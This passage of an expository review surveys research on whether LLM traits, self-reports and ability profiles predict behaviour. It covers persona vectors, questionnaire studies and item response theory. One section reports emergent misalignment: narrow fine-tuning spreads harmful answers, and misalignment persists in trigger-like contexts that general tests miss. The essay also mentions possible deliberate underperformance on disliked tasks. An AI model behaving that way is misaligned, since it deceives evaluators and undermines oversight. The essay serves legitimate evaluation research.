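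Another large study suggests that a model's behavior in one kind of game doesn't always predict its behavior in another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, again varying the rules, the opponent and the stage of the game. The prompts used abstract labels for the options in random order, so a model couldn't choose an option because it was called "cooperate". Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in bargaining games. Cooperation and toughness in bargaining appear to be separate tendencies, although an evaluator could easily have combined them in one "prosociality" score.

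The same study includes a case where a model's track record did not predict its behavior. In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 also became less cooperative in the last round, but only fell to 57%. A forecast based on Gemini's first nine rounds would have been badly wrong about the tenth, because the other player could no longer retaliate. A forecaster who had watched Gemini finish several earlier games would have predicted the drop.

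### Character traits in a model's activations

The best experimental evidence for broad dispositions comes from experiments that alter a model's internal state to change its tendencies. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A researcher can record the activations during kind replies and during unkind ones, then subtract the unkind average from the kind average. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it to the activations during later replies should make the model kinder, and measuring how far the activations lie along it should indicate how kind the next reply will be. In 2025, Chen and colleagues called such directions *persona vectors* and proposed using them to monitor and control character traits. If adding one direction changes the model's behavior in many unrelated situations, the model has something that can reasonably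 be called a trait.

Zhang, Wang and Su tested consistency across situations in one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the Big Five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to shared situations and looked for features that were active far more often for one side of the pairs. These features still separated the two sides after rewording, so they didn't depend on particular phrases.

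They then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice on a separate set of everyday situations. The table shows the share of the model's valid choices that matched a high level of the trait. The last two columns show the results of persona prompts, which told the model to behave like a person with the trait or its opposite.

| Trait | Feature reversed | No change | Feature strengthened | Low persona | High persona |
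|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

All five shares moved in the expected direction, but openness barely changed, even though the persona prompt changed it easily. The shares are also averages over situations, so extraversion could have risen from 0.45 to 0.66 because a fifth of the choices flipped and the rest stayed the same. That would be much weaker evidence for a general trait than a small shift in every situation.

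The experiment also tested a vector made by the simple subtraction method described above. For neuroticism, only 14% of the model's answers were valid when it was steered in one direction, and 28% in the other. The trait score on those few valid answers could still look impressive, so steering experiments need to report how often the model still answers sensibly, as Zhang, Wang and Su did. They also found that their features produced gains and losses on social tasks, which they match to research on humans. The match is suggestive, but it is fairly easy to match a mixed pattern over many abilities after the fact.

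A model's internal activity for the same trait may also vary by topic. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, searched Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B separately on each of 30 conversation topics for neurons that responded to contrasting personality prompts. On a map of the activation patterns, the most distant topics within a single trait were about as far apart as different traits. Questions about the same topic clustered together, which resembles Mischel's "if ... then ..." signatures.

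For steering, however, the differences between topics mattered less than expected from the map. Wei and colleagues' method, which takes the topic into account, scored an average of 9.26 out of 10 on their own benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. An earlier neuron-based method scored 9.09. So steering towards a trait in the same way on every topic can work well even when the model's internal details vary with the topic.

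### Emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This spread of bad conduct far beyond the narrow task in the training data is called *emergent misalignment*. It differs from an ordinary loss of safeguards, in which a model just refuses fewer harmful requests.

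Bad training in one class of tasks can change a model's behaviour in others, which is hard to explain if its behaviour in each class is a separate habit. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It appears even when the training changes the model only through a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights.

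Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a latent bad persona, which they can locate and steer through a few directions in the activations. Others think the model picks up the intent or context implied by the data, and still others attribute the effect to the training process itself. If there is a persona, measuring its strength should predict the model's behavior on many tasks. But its behavior should depend more on how closely a new task resembles the training data if the model has learned what kind of context it is in.

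In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after the same narrow fine-tuning, a model gave much worse answers to some test questions than to others. They could predict these differences from the model's activations on the test questions before the fine-tuning. So even with emergent misalignment, where a broad disposition is most plausible, forecasting behaviour on a particular question requires information about that question.

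A single misalignment score can also combine different kinds of failure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark that measures eight misaligned behaviours separately. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, because any fine-tuning can change a model's answers. It also tracks capability, coherence and refusals, so that researchers don't mistake a damaged model for a misaligned one.

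Attempts to repair or prevent the problem show the most important limit of trait-style evaluation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three of them. One mixes harmless examples into the bad data, and another trains the model further on helpful, honest and harmless replies. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to behave badly during training, in the hope that the model won't do so without the instruction. All three reduced misalignment on standard tests. But some misalignment remained in contexts that resembled the original bad data, where the models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones.

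A good score on general questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring. Logs would have failed too if no user had happened to supply the trigger. Only a work-sample test that included the right context would have revealed the problem, and the evaluator would have needed some idea of what the model had learned from. (A context that looks like a test can be a trigger of its own, if the model has evaluation awareness.)

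### Inducing a trait and telling models apart

Emergent misalignment and steering experiments show that one change can affect a model's behaviour on many tasks. But a useful trait score must distinguish between the models a company might actually choose, and the differences between those models may have other causes. Similarly, alcohol makes almost everyone clumsier at almost everything, but sober job applicants differ in dexterity for other reasons, so a breathalyser test would not help rank them.

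The five-part split makes this precise. Suppose that training could push any model's rate of giving way from 15% to 60% in every kind of dispute. That would be a powerful and very general trait. Now suppose that developers all avoid such training, so that the general tendencies of the models on sale have a standard deviation of only 2 points, while their own deviations in particular task classes have one of 5. The correlation between a perfect trait score and the rate in one task class would be

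2 / √(2² + 5²) = 0.37

The trait is real and has a very large effect on an individual model, but the score would still be a weak guide for choosing among these products. If one product had a general tendency 10 points above the rest, the score would be valuable for identifying that product.

Whether a trait score can separate ordinary models depends on the trait. In Affonso's games, the 25 models had similar scores for coordination (0.62 to 0.85) and competitiveness (0.28 to 0.38), and 20 of them scored below 0.09 on a measure of risk-taking. A risk score would therefore barely separate most of them, even though researchers might well be able to induce recklessness in any of them. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability.

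So cooperation does distinguish deployed models, at least in such games, but it doesn't carry over to bargaining or last from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. In either case, a company that used the old model's logs or cooperation score to predict how the new one would behave would have been badly wrong.

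Persona vectors and similar measures could be most useful when a model is retrained. They may do little to help rank ten ordinary products, but a developer can use them to compare one model before and after an update. A large shift in a general tendency would be a sign that the model's old track record no longer applies, even for kinds of tasks that the new training didn't include.

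## Experiments on questionnaires and self-reports as predictors of conduct

The easiest way to get a trait score for a model is to ask it. The homework company could ask its model how agreeable it is, on the theory that agreeable characters give in more easily. It could also ask whether the model intends to keep to its correct answers when pupils dispute them. Both answers are self-reports, but the first is about a general trait and the second is about a specific behavior. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this difference affects how well self-reports predict conduct, though less than it first appears.

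### Personality questionnaires and laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a standard Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). They then gave the models tasks from psychology experiments that had linked these traits to human behaviour.

In one task, a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards won points and bad cards lost them, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk. Another task measured stereotyping by having the model match names from two social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. In a third, the model answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again when reviewing the answer. Han and colleagues measured honesty in two ways, by comparing the model's initial confidence with its accuracy and with its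 later confidence. Finally, the model answered moral dilemmas on its own and then again after a user had stated the opposite opinion. Its sycophancy score was higher the more often it switched to the user's side.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than the small models, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

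These numbers are weaker evidence against self-reports than they look. At the usual threshold, chance alone should make about 5% of links significant, so 24% suggests that the self-reports had some connection with behaviour. But the links did not follow the human pattern. If models that called themselves agreeable were reliably less sycophantic, that would count against them in the study, but a forecaster who knew about the link could use it.

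The design also leaves out most of what a buyer cares about. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and task, using 27 runs that differed only in the standing instructions, the amount of randomness and the random draw. In terms of the five-part split, they mostly tested whether the noise in a model's self-report matched the noise in its behaviour. Suppose one model always rates its agreeableness at 2 out of 5 and gives way to 10% of pupils, while another always rates itself at 4 and gives way to 30%. The self-report tells the two apart perfectly, yet neither model varies enough on its own to show any correlation. (Han and colleagues also pooled models by size and family, and found patchy results there too.)

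Their persona experiment avoids this problem by creating variation on purpose. They told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested which measurements predicted whether a model had received the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by more than 35. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most about 1.4. The persona strongly affected how models described themselves but hardly affected whether they gave way to users. Personas did clearly shift the advice a model gave in the steering experiment by Zhang, Wang and Su, but each choice in that experiment expressed the trait directly.

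### Items that reveal what they measure

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaire results with the way models respond to everyday requests. It uses 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies. Human raters judged how closely each reply resembled their own thinking and also filled in questionnaires on personality and values. A reply was tagged "agreeable", for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

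Song and colleagues used eight open models, because they needed to read off the probability that a model gives to a particular text. A model's score for a trait was

score = average over queries of the average log P(reply | query), for replies tagged with the trait

where log P is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that reply. The scores put the five traits in order for each model, from the one its likely replies express most to the one they express least.

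Two Big Five questionnaires, with 44 and 10 items, produced similar rankings, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.77. Their correlations with the reply probabilities were much lower, at 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. For ten human values, such as power and benevolence, two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.3 with the reply probabilities.

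A correlation between rankings of only five traits is unreliable. The 0.26 is an average of correlations that range from −0.50 for two of the models to 0.90 for Qwen3-235B, so it is a poor guide to any one model. Still, chance would not readily produce a gap as large as the one between 0.77 and 0.26. The prewritten replies are also related to the questionnaires, since people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with. This held even for people whom Song and colleagues had left out when they matched replies to traits.

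Song and colleagues' explanation is that models can tell what a questionnaire item measures from its wording. An item about having "a forgiving nature" clearly concerns agreeableness. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may also express agreeableness, but the wording doesn't make that obvious. The researchers showed models each text with the definition of a trait and asked whether the text measured it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models scored 0.83 for the long Big Five questionnaire and 0.09 for the replies. A model that recognises the agreeableness items can give them consistent, socially approved answers without having any tendency that would show up elsewhere.

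To test this, Song and colleagues disguised the items, for instance by changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the original wording, the trait behind each item explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the long Big Five questionnaire. With the disguised wording, it explained 24%, compared with about 9% for random groupings. The figure fell in all eight models. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance.

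Disguising an item may also make it more extreme, so a moderately talkative person could honestly reject the new version. Hiding the cues may therefore not explain the whole drop. But the questionnaire results matched the reply probabilities more closely after the rewording, as Song and colleagues' account predicts.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models from before and after this training, the share of variation explained by the targeted value rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but did not rise on the disguised ones. Han and colleagues likewise found that this training made Big Five self-reports 40% less variable. A consistent questionnaire profile may therefore reflect a model's ability to recognise questionnaires more than consistency in its conduct.

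### Intentions towards one act

The weak results for the Big Five could also be due to the breadth of its traits. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates at more than about 0.20 with a specific act. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team as before, therefore tried a narrower instrument in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They took it from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Ajzen developed after his work with Fishbein on matching attitudes to acts.

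The theory of planned behaviour holds that intentions lead to acts, and that three things shape a person's intention: their attitude towards the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they believe they have. A questionnaire built on the theory asks about one precisely specified act. In a 2001 meta-analysis of studies of people, intentions measured this way correlated at 0.47 with behaviour. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, which in people is about 22% for a specific intention and about 4% for a broad trait.

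Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models two kinds of questionnaire and tested them on four tasks, covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. One kind was general ("I see myself as someone who is cautious"), and the other was about the task itself ("When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully"). The prompts did not tell the models to act in line with their answers. Each task-specific questionnaire came in two opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. Combined with 27 settings for randomness and instructions, the two versions gave 54 observations per model and task, and the correlations again describe variation within one model.

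When the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, scores on the specific questionnaire correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, which is within the human range. The correlation for the Big Five was at most 0.07. Only three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three ran in the wrong direction.

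The experiment's design produces part of the 0.40. As Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Questions about flipping cards carefully are a hint to flip cards carefully, and the opposite version is a hint to be bold. The two versions can therefore move the self-report and the behaviour together even in a model with no settled attitude to risk. The Big Five items give no such hint because they don't mention the card game. This difference alone could explain why the specific questionnaire predicted behaviour better, whether or not it measures the model any better.

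Pupils who open the homework helper start a new conversation with no questionnaire in it. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this case by running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with matching settings. They also checked whether the self-reports and the behaviour each stayed consistent from one arrangement to the other.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, shared conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report repeated | Behaviour repeated |
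|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link for honesty mostly remained, while the link for sycophancy disappeared. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall. For Qwen3-235B, the one success in *The Personality Illusion*, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The honesty row uses the model's attitude, and the first two columns of the other rows use its intention. The choice of measure for honesty is a little uncertain, because the main text pairs honesty with attitude while an appendix pairs it with perceived control.

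For implicit bias, the link between self-report and behavior held up, but it was negative. In settings where a model expressed a stronger intention to sort names without bias, it gave more stereotyped answers. In people, stated views and scores on implicit bias tests usually have a weak positive correlation, about 0.15 to 0.25, and only occasionally a negative one. Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that safety training has changed what models report more than it has changed their associations. A stable negative link could be used for forecasting if someone had established it first, but anyone who took the stated intention at face value would be misled.

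The last column comes close to a direct test of a track record, since it correlates behaviour in one arrangement with behaviour in the other. Earlier behaviour predicted later behaviour much better than the self-report did in the card game (0.41 against 0.12), and somewhat better for implicit bias (0.98 against 0.66, ignoring the sign). The two were about equally good for honesty, and neither was useful for sycophancy.

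The sycophancy result needs careful interpretation because the two arrangements differed in an important way. One put a questionnaire about deferring to others in front of the model, and the other didn't. Three models also had correlations of about −0.9 between their sycophancy in the two arrangements. Removing the questionnaire should produce a correlation near zero, so something else probably contributed. The scoring may be one cause, because it reverses the sign of the outcome between the two versions of the questionnaire. A model could also give way in 30% of disputes both times and still show no correlation across settings. In that case, the homework company would be right to forecast the same rate as last time, despite the −0.02 in the table.

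Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 detailed character descriptions, which made self-reports more repeatable in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. The descriptions didn't restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and the link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38. A tutoring company that gives its model a firm, confident character may therefore get a model that describes itself as firm but still gives way.

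### Differences between models

Correlations within one model can't show whether a questionnaire helps a buyer choose between models. Kocielnik and colleagues report in an appendix that differences in self-report between their eleven models correlated with differences in behaviour, and they call self-report a useful tool for choosing a model. A correlation across so few models would be very uncertain, and two larger comparisons are evidence against it.

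In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human scales for sexism, racism and moral values. They paired each scale with a task real users might set. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, and used word lists to identify stereotyped language. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, they had the models advise users on everyday dilemmas.

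Agreement between two questionnaires did not show that either predicted conduct. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as happens with people, but on both scales the models with lower scores tended to behave worse in the task matched to each scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous". The moral scales had at best a weak positive link with the models' advice.

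Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed, so much of that model's score must reflect the order. The negative correlations deserve some caution because they rest on 16 models (one couldn't follow the task instructions) from a handful of families, and on one task per scale. For racism, larger models within a family tended to have better scores and worse behaviour, so size may explain part of the reversal.

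*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026), turned 155 questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 *situational judgment tests*, which employers also give to job applicants. Each test describes a realistic situation with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Every human rater preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

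Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models how far they agreed with questionnaire statements, reworded as policies for giving advice, and compared the answers with the advice the models gave. The researchers used only situations on which human raters disagreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

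That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the middle of a seven-point scale needn't correspond to 50% of recommendations. The percentage also depends on how tempting the impulsive options were, and tamer scenarios would have lowered it without any change in the models. The better evidence is that self-reports often ranked the models incorrectly within a trait. In a shorter account under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) reach a more modest conclusion than the paper's, saying that the results suggest "potential limitations" of self-report and don't settle the debate.

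In the same data, a model's record predicted its answers well when the situation was identical. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled each model 20 times per situation. Even where human raters split evenly, a model gave its majority answer more than 90% of the time on average, so one trial would usually have been enough to predict the next. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, compared with an average of about 62% for ten coin flips. For this kind of advice, a forecaster could therefore do quite well by looking at what other models recommend, without asking the model anything about itself. However, these results come from repeating the same question. A task class requires predicting answers in new situations that test the same statement, which is harder.

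### Preferences and trained-in tendencies

Self-reports predict conduct better when the questions are about particular things rather than traits. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured which entities each of five frontier models preferred, using two independent methods that gave highly consistent answers. The models then advised simulated users on donations, including users whose priorities conflicted with the model's preferences. Without being told to act on their preferences, all five models gave advice that followed them and refused requests more often when the request involved an entity they preferred less.

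Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect the quality of models' work, because of the worry that advanced models might deliberately do worse on tasks they dislike. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model was less accurate for them, and two showed no effect. On complex agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference. A preference score would therefore help predict a model's advice about a charity, but would hardly help predict how well it would do the charity's accounts.

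A model's preference between two entities closely matches its advice about them, but is much less related to its accuracy. Ajzen and Fishbein found the same pattern in people. The preference most closely matches other choices of the same form. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) inferred rankings from the choices that seven models made between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or countries. The rankings predicted new choices between pairs with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive, but it is close to using a work sample to predict a longer work sample. The "utility-behavior gap" in the paper's subtitle concerns what happens outside such choices.

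A model's preferences may affect its effort in ways that accuracy scores don't reveal. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. This is consistent with the null result from Slama and colleagues, because persistence and performance are different outcomes.

Games allow a stricter comparison because researchers can infer preferences from a model's moves as well as its answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted only to direct questions to predict how games would end. It looked only at the final round, when a player has no future moves to plan for, so a bad prediction couldn't be explained by the model giving something up now to gain more later. The predictions still differed from what happened, most consistently in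 how much money the model took for itself. The errors for the partner's payoff and for an environmental outcome varied by game and model, so a forecaster couldn't fix them with one general correction.

Self-reports have done best at describing behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without ever describing that behaviour in the training data. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices said they were inclined to take risks. A narrow question could therefore help an auditor notice a tendency that nobody had disclosed. Whether the answer draws on knowledge of that particular model is a separate question. This kind of training makes models differ far more than commercial models usually do, so the result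 doesn't contradict the poor rankings that Jung and Taubenfeld found.

### Self-reports and other trait measures

When a questionnaire fails to predict a model's conduct, the model may have no general tendency of the kind being measured, or it may have one that its answers misreport because it was trained to give the answers expected of a good assistant. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. To do so, researchers would have to measure the trait from behaviour on one set of tasks and test whether that score predicts behaviour on others.

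Song and colleagues come closest to this, and their result counts against broad traits as well as self-report. If a model had a general tendency to be agreeable, it should assign relatively high probabilities to agreeable replies across many queries. But grouping replies by the trait they expressed explained no more of the variation in their probability than grouping them at random. This measure could miss a modest tendency, because a reply's probability depends heavily on its length and wording. Even human judgments of the same replies showed little structure. When Song and colleagues scored the replies by how strongly people identified with them, the values expressed explained about 8% of the variation, compared with 2% for random groupings.

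The choice of criterion also puts broad measures at a disadvantage. Han, Kocielnik and their colleagues compared the Big Five with one task at a time. Even an accurate measure of a broad trait would predict a single task poorly, as it would have for the boys in Newcomb's camp study. A fair test would use a broad score to predict a model's average conduct over dozens of varied tasks. Neither experiment could do that, because each had only four or five tasks, one of which gave results in the opposite direction.

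The homework company shouldn't choose a model because of its stated intention to stand firm. The company needs to predict one narrow behaviour, sycophancy, in fresh conversations with pupils, and the model's stated intentions didn't predict its behaviour in fresh conversations. A score based on how often the model gave way in many other kinds of dispute would also be a trait measure, but the failure of the questionnaires isn't evidence against such a score. The company would have to check it against disputes with pupils.

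## Statistical profiles of ability and tendency, tested on new tasks

Researchers can also measure traits without a questionnaire, by giving a model many different tasks and inferring from its successes and failures how much of an ability or tendency it has. They can then use the result to predict how it will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. Broad measurement is most useful for these new tasks, because the model has no track record on them. If the homework company adds an advanced algebra course, for example, it can't tell directly from its logs of fractions questions how often the model will get the algebra right.

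### Item response theory

Educational testers make this kind of prediction with item response theory, which places people and questions on a single scale. A person's position on the scale is their ability, and a question's position is its difficulty. In the common version that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the probability of a correct answer is

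P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability and b is the difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a test taker has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches their ability. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance falls as questions get harder.

Suppose that fractions questions have a difficulty of 1, advanced algebra questions have a difficulty of 3, and a is 1.5 for both. The model gets 82% of the fractions right. Solving the formula for θ gives an ability of 1 + ln(0.82/0.18)/1.5, or about 2. The forecast for algebra is then σ(1.5 × (2 − 3)), or 18%. A company that expected the same success rate on algebra as on fractions would be wrong by 64 points. A rival model that gets 92% of the fractions right has an ability of about 2.63 and should get 36% of the algebra right, so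 its lead grows from 10 points on fractions to 18 points on algebra.

This forecast assumes that one ability governs both subjects. In the five-part split, θ corresponds to the model's general tendency and b to the pull of the situation, but the formula has no term for the model's own deviation. If the model is much worse at algebra than its fractions score suggests, a work-sample test would reveal this but the formula will not.

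The company also has to know how hard the algebra is. Testers usually estimate difficulties and abilities together, from the answers of many test takers, so a new question has no difficulty estimate until enough of them have tried it. The estimates also depend on who took the test. That is manageable with schoolchildren, since each year's group is much like the last, but harder with AI models because new ones keep replacing old ones.

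### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by rating each question from its text. Their 18 scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each step up should mean that about a tenth as many people could answer, so that a given level is about equally demanding on every scale.

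Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A model may have memorised a familiar question, and ten simple sums give it ten chances to make a mistake. A further number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

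In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Outsiders might agree less, but the scales can be useful without perfect human agreement if the ratings predict what models get right.

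To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any question that has a higher level on another scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

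The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test, which may differ from the trait in their titles. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could do badly on it for reasons unrelated to logic. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain only a narrow range of difficulty.

### Familiar questions, new tasks and new benchmarks

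Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with random forests, which average many decision trees, rather than with the 18 ability scores. They trained a separate predictor for each model, using the ratings of each question to predict whether the model would succeed or fail on it. Each predictor is therefore a broad track record, sorted by what the questions demand instead of by subject.

They compared it with two predictors that learned from the text of the questions. One was a random forest that used the average of the words' numerical representations. The other was a small Llama model, fine-tuned to read a question and predict whether the model under study would answer it correctly. The researchers tested all three predictors on 15 models in three conditions: new questions from familiar tasks, tasks left out of the training data, and whole benchmarks left out of it.

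The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. Both are averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

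| What was new | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| The task | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| The benchmark | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling successes from failures, but their predictions were better calibrated. Training took seconds once GPT-4o had rated the questions, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama. On new benchmarks, the ratings were clearly better at both calibration and telling successes from failures, because the amount of reasoning a question demands still helps predict success when the subject changes, while its wording is a poor guide.

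The row for new tasks is the relevant one for the algebra course. Its calibration error of 2.2 points appears to cover many tasks together, so the company can't assume that its forecast for algebra will be within 2 points. If the predictor is 10 points too optimistic about algebra and 10 points too pessimistic about history, the two errors can cancel out in the combined figure.

The advantage was also smaller for the strongest models. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a lack of very hard questions. Because o1 got 84% of the battery right, it left few failures to learn from, and stronger models would leave even fewer without harder questions.

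The comparison leaves out a simple baseline, the model's success rate on earlier questions from the same task. That rate alone can produce a good AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90% of one task right and 40% of another, and a test has equal numbers of questions from each. A forecaster who predicts 90% for every question in the first task and 40% for every question in the second achieves an AUROC of 0.77, even if they can't tell hard questions from easy ones within either task. So the 0.84 on familiar tasks doesn't show that demand ratings predict better than a track record. The ratings are valuable on new tasks, where no such record exists.

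Accurate predictions don't show that models have 18 separate abilities either. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set. The profile may still help explain a failure, for example by showing that a model lacks knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes that version, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, GPT-4o succeeded on 71% of the battery in the 2025 preprint, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The 88% accuracy is also easy to confuse with the preprint's AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which has the same value but isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

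All of these results come from questions with an objectively right answer that another model can grade. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long passages or have many valid answers, and few of their questions involve other people's beliefs and intentions. The results cover only performance on more benchmark questions, so they don't show whether pupils understand the model's explanation of the algebra.

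### A few scores that predict the rest

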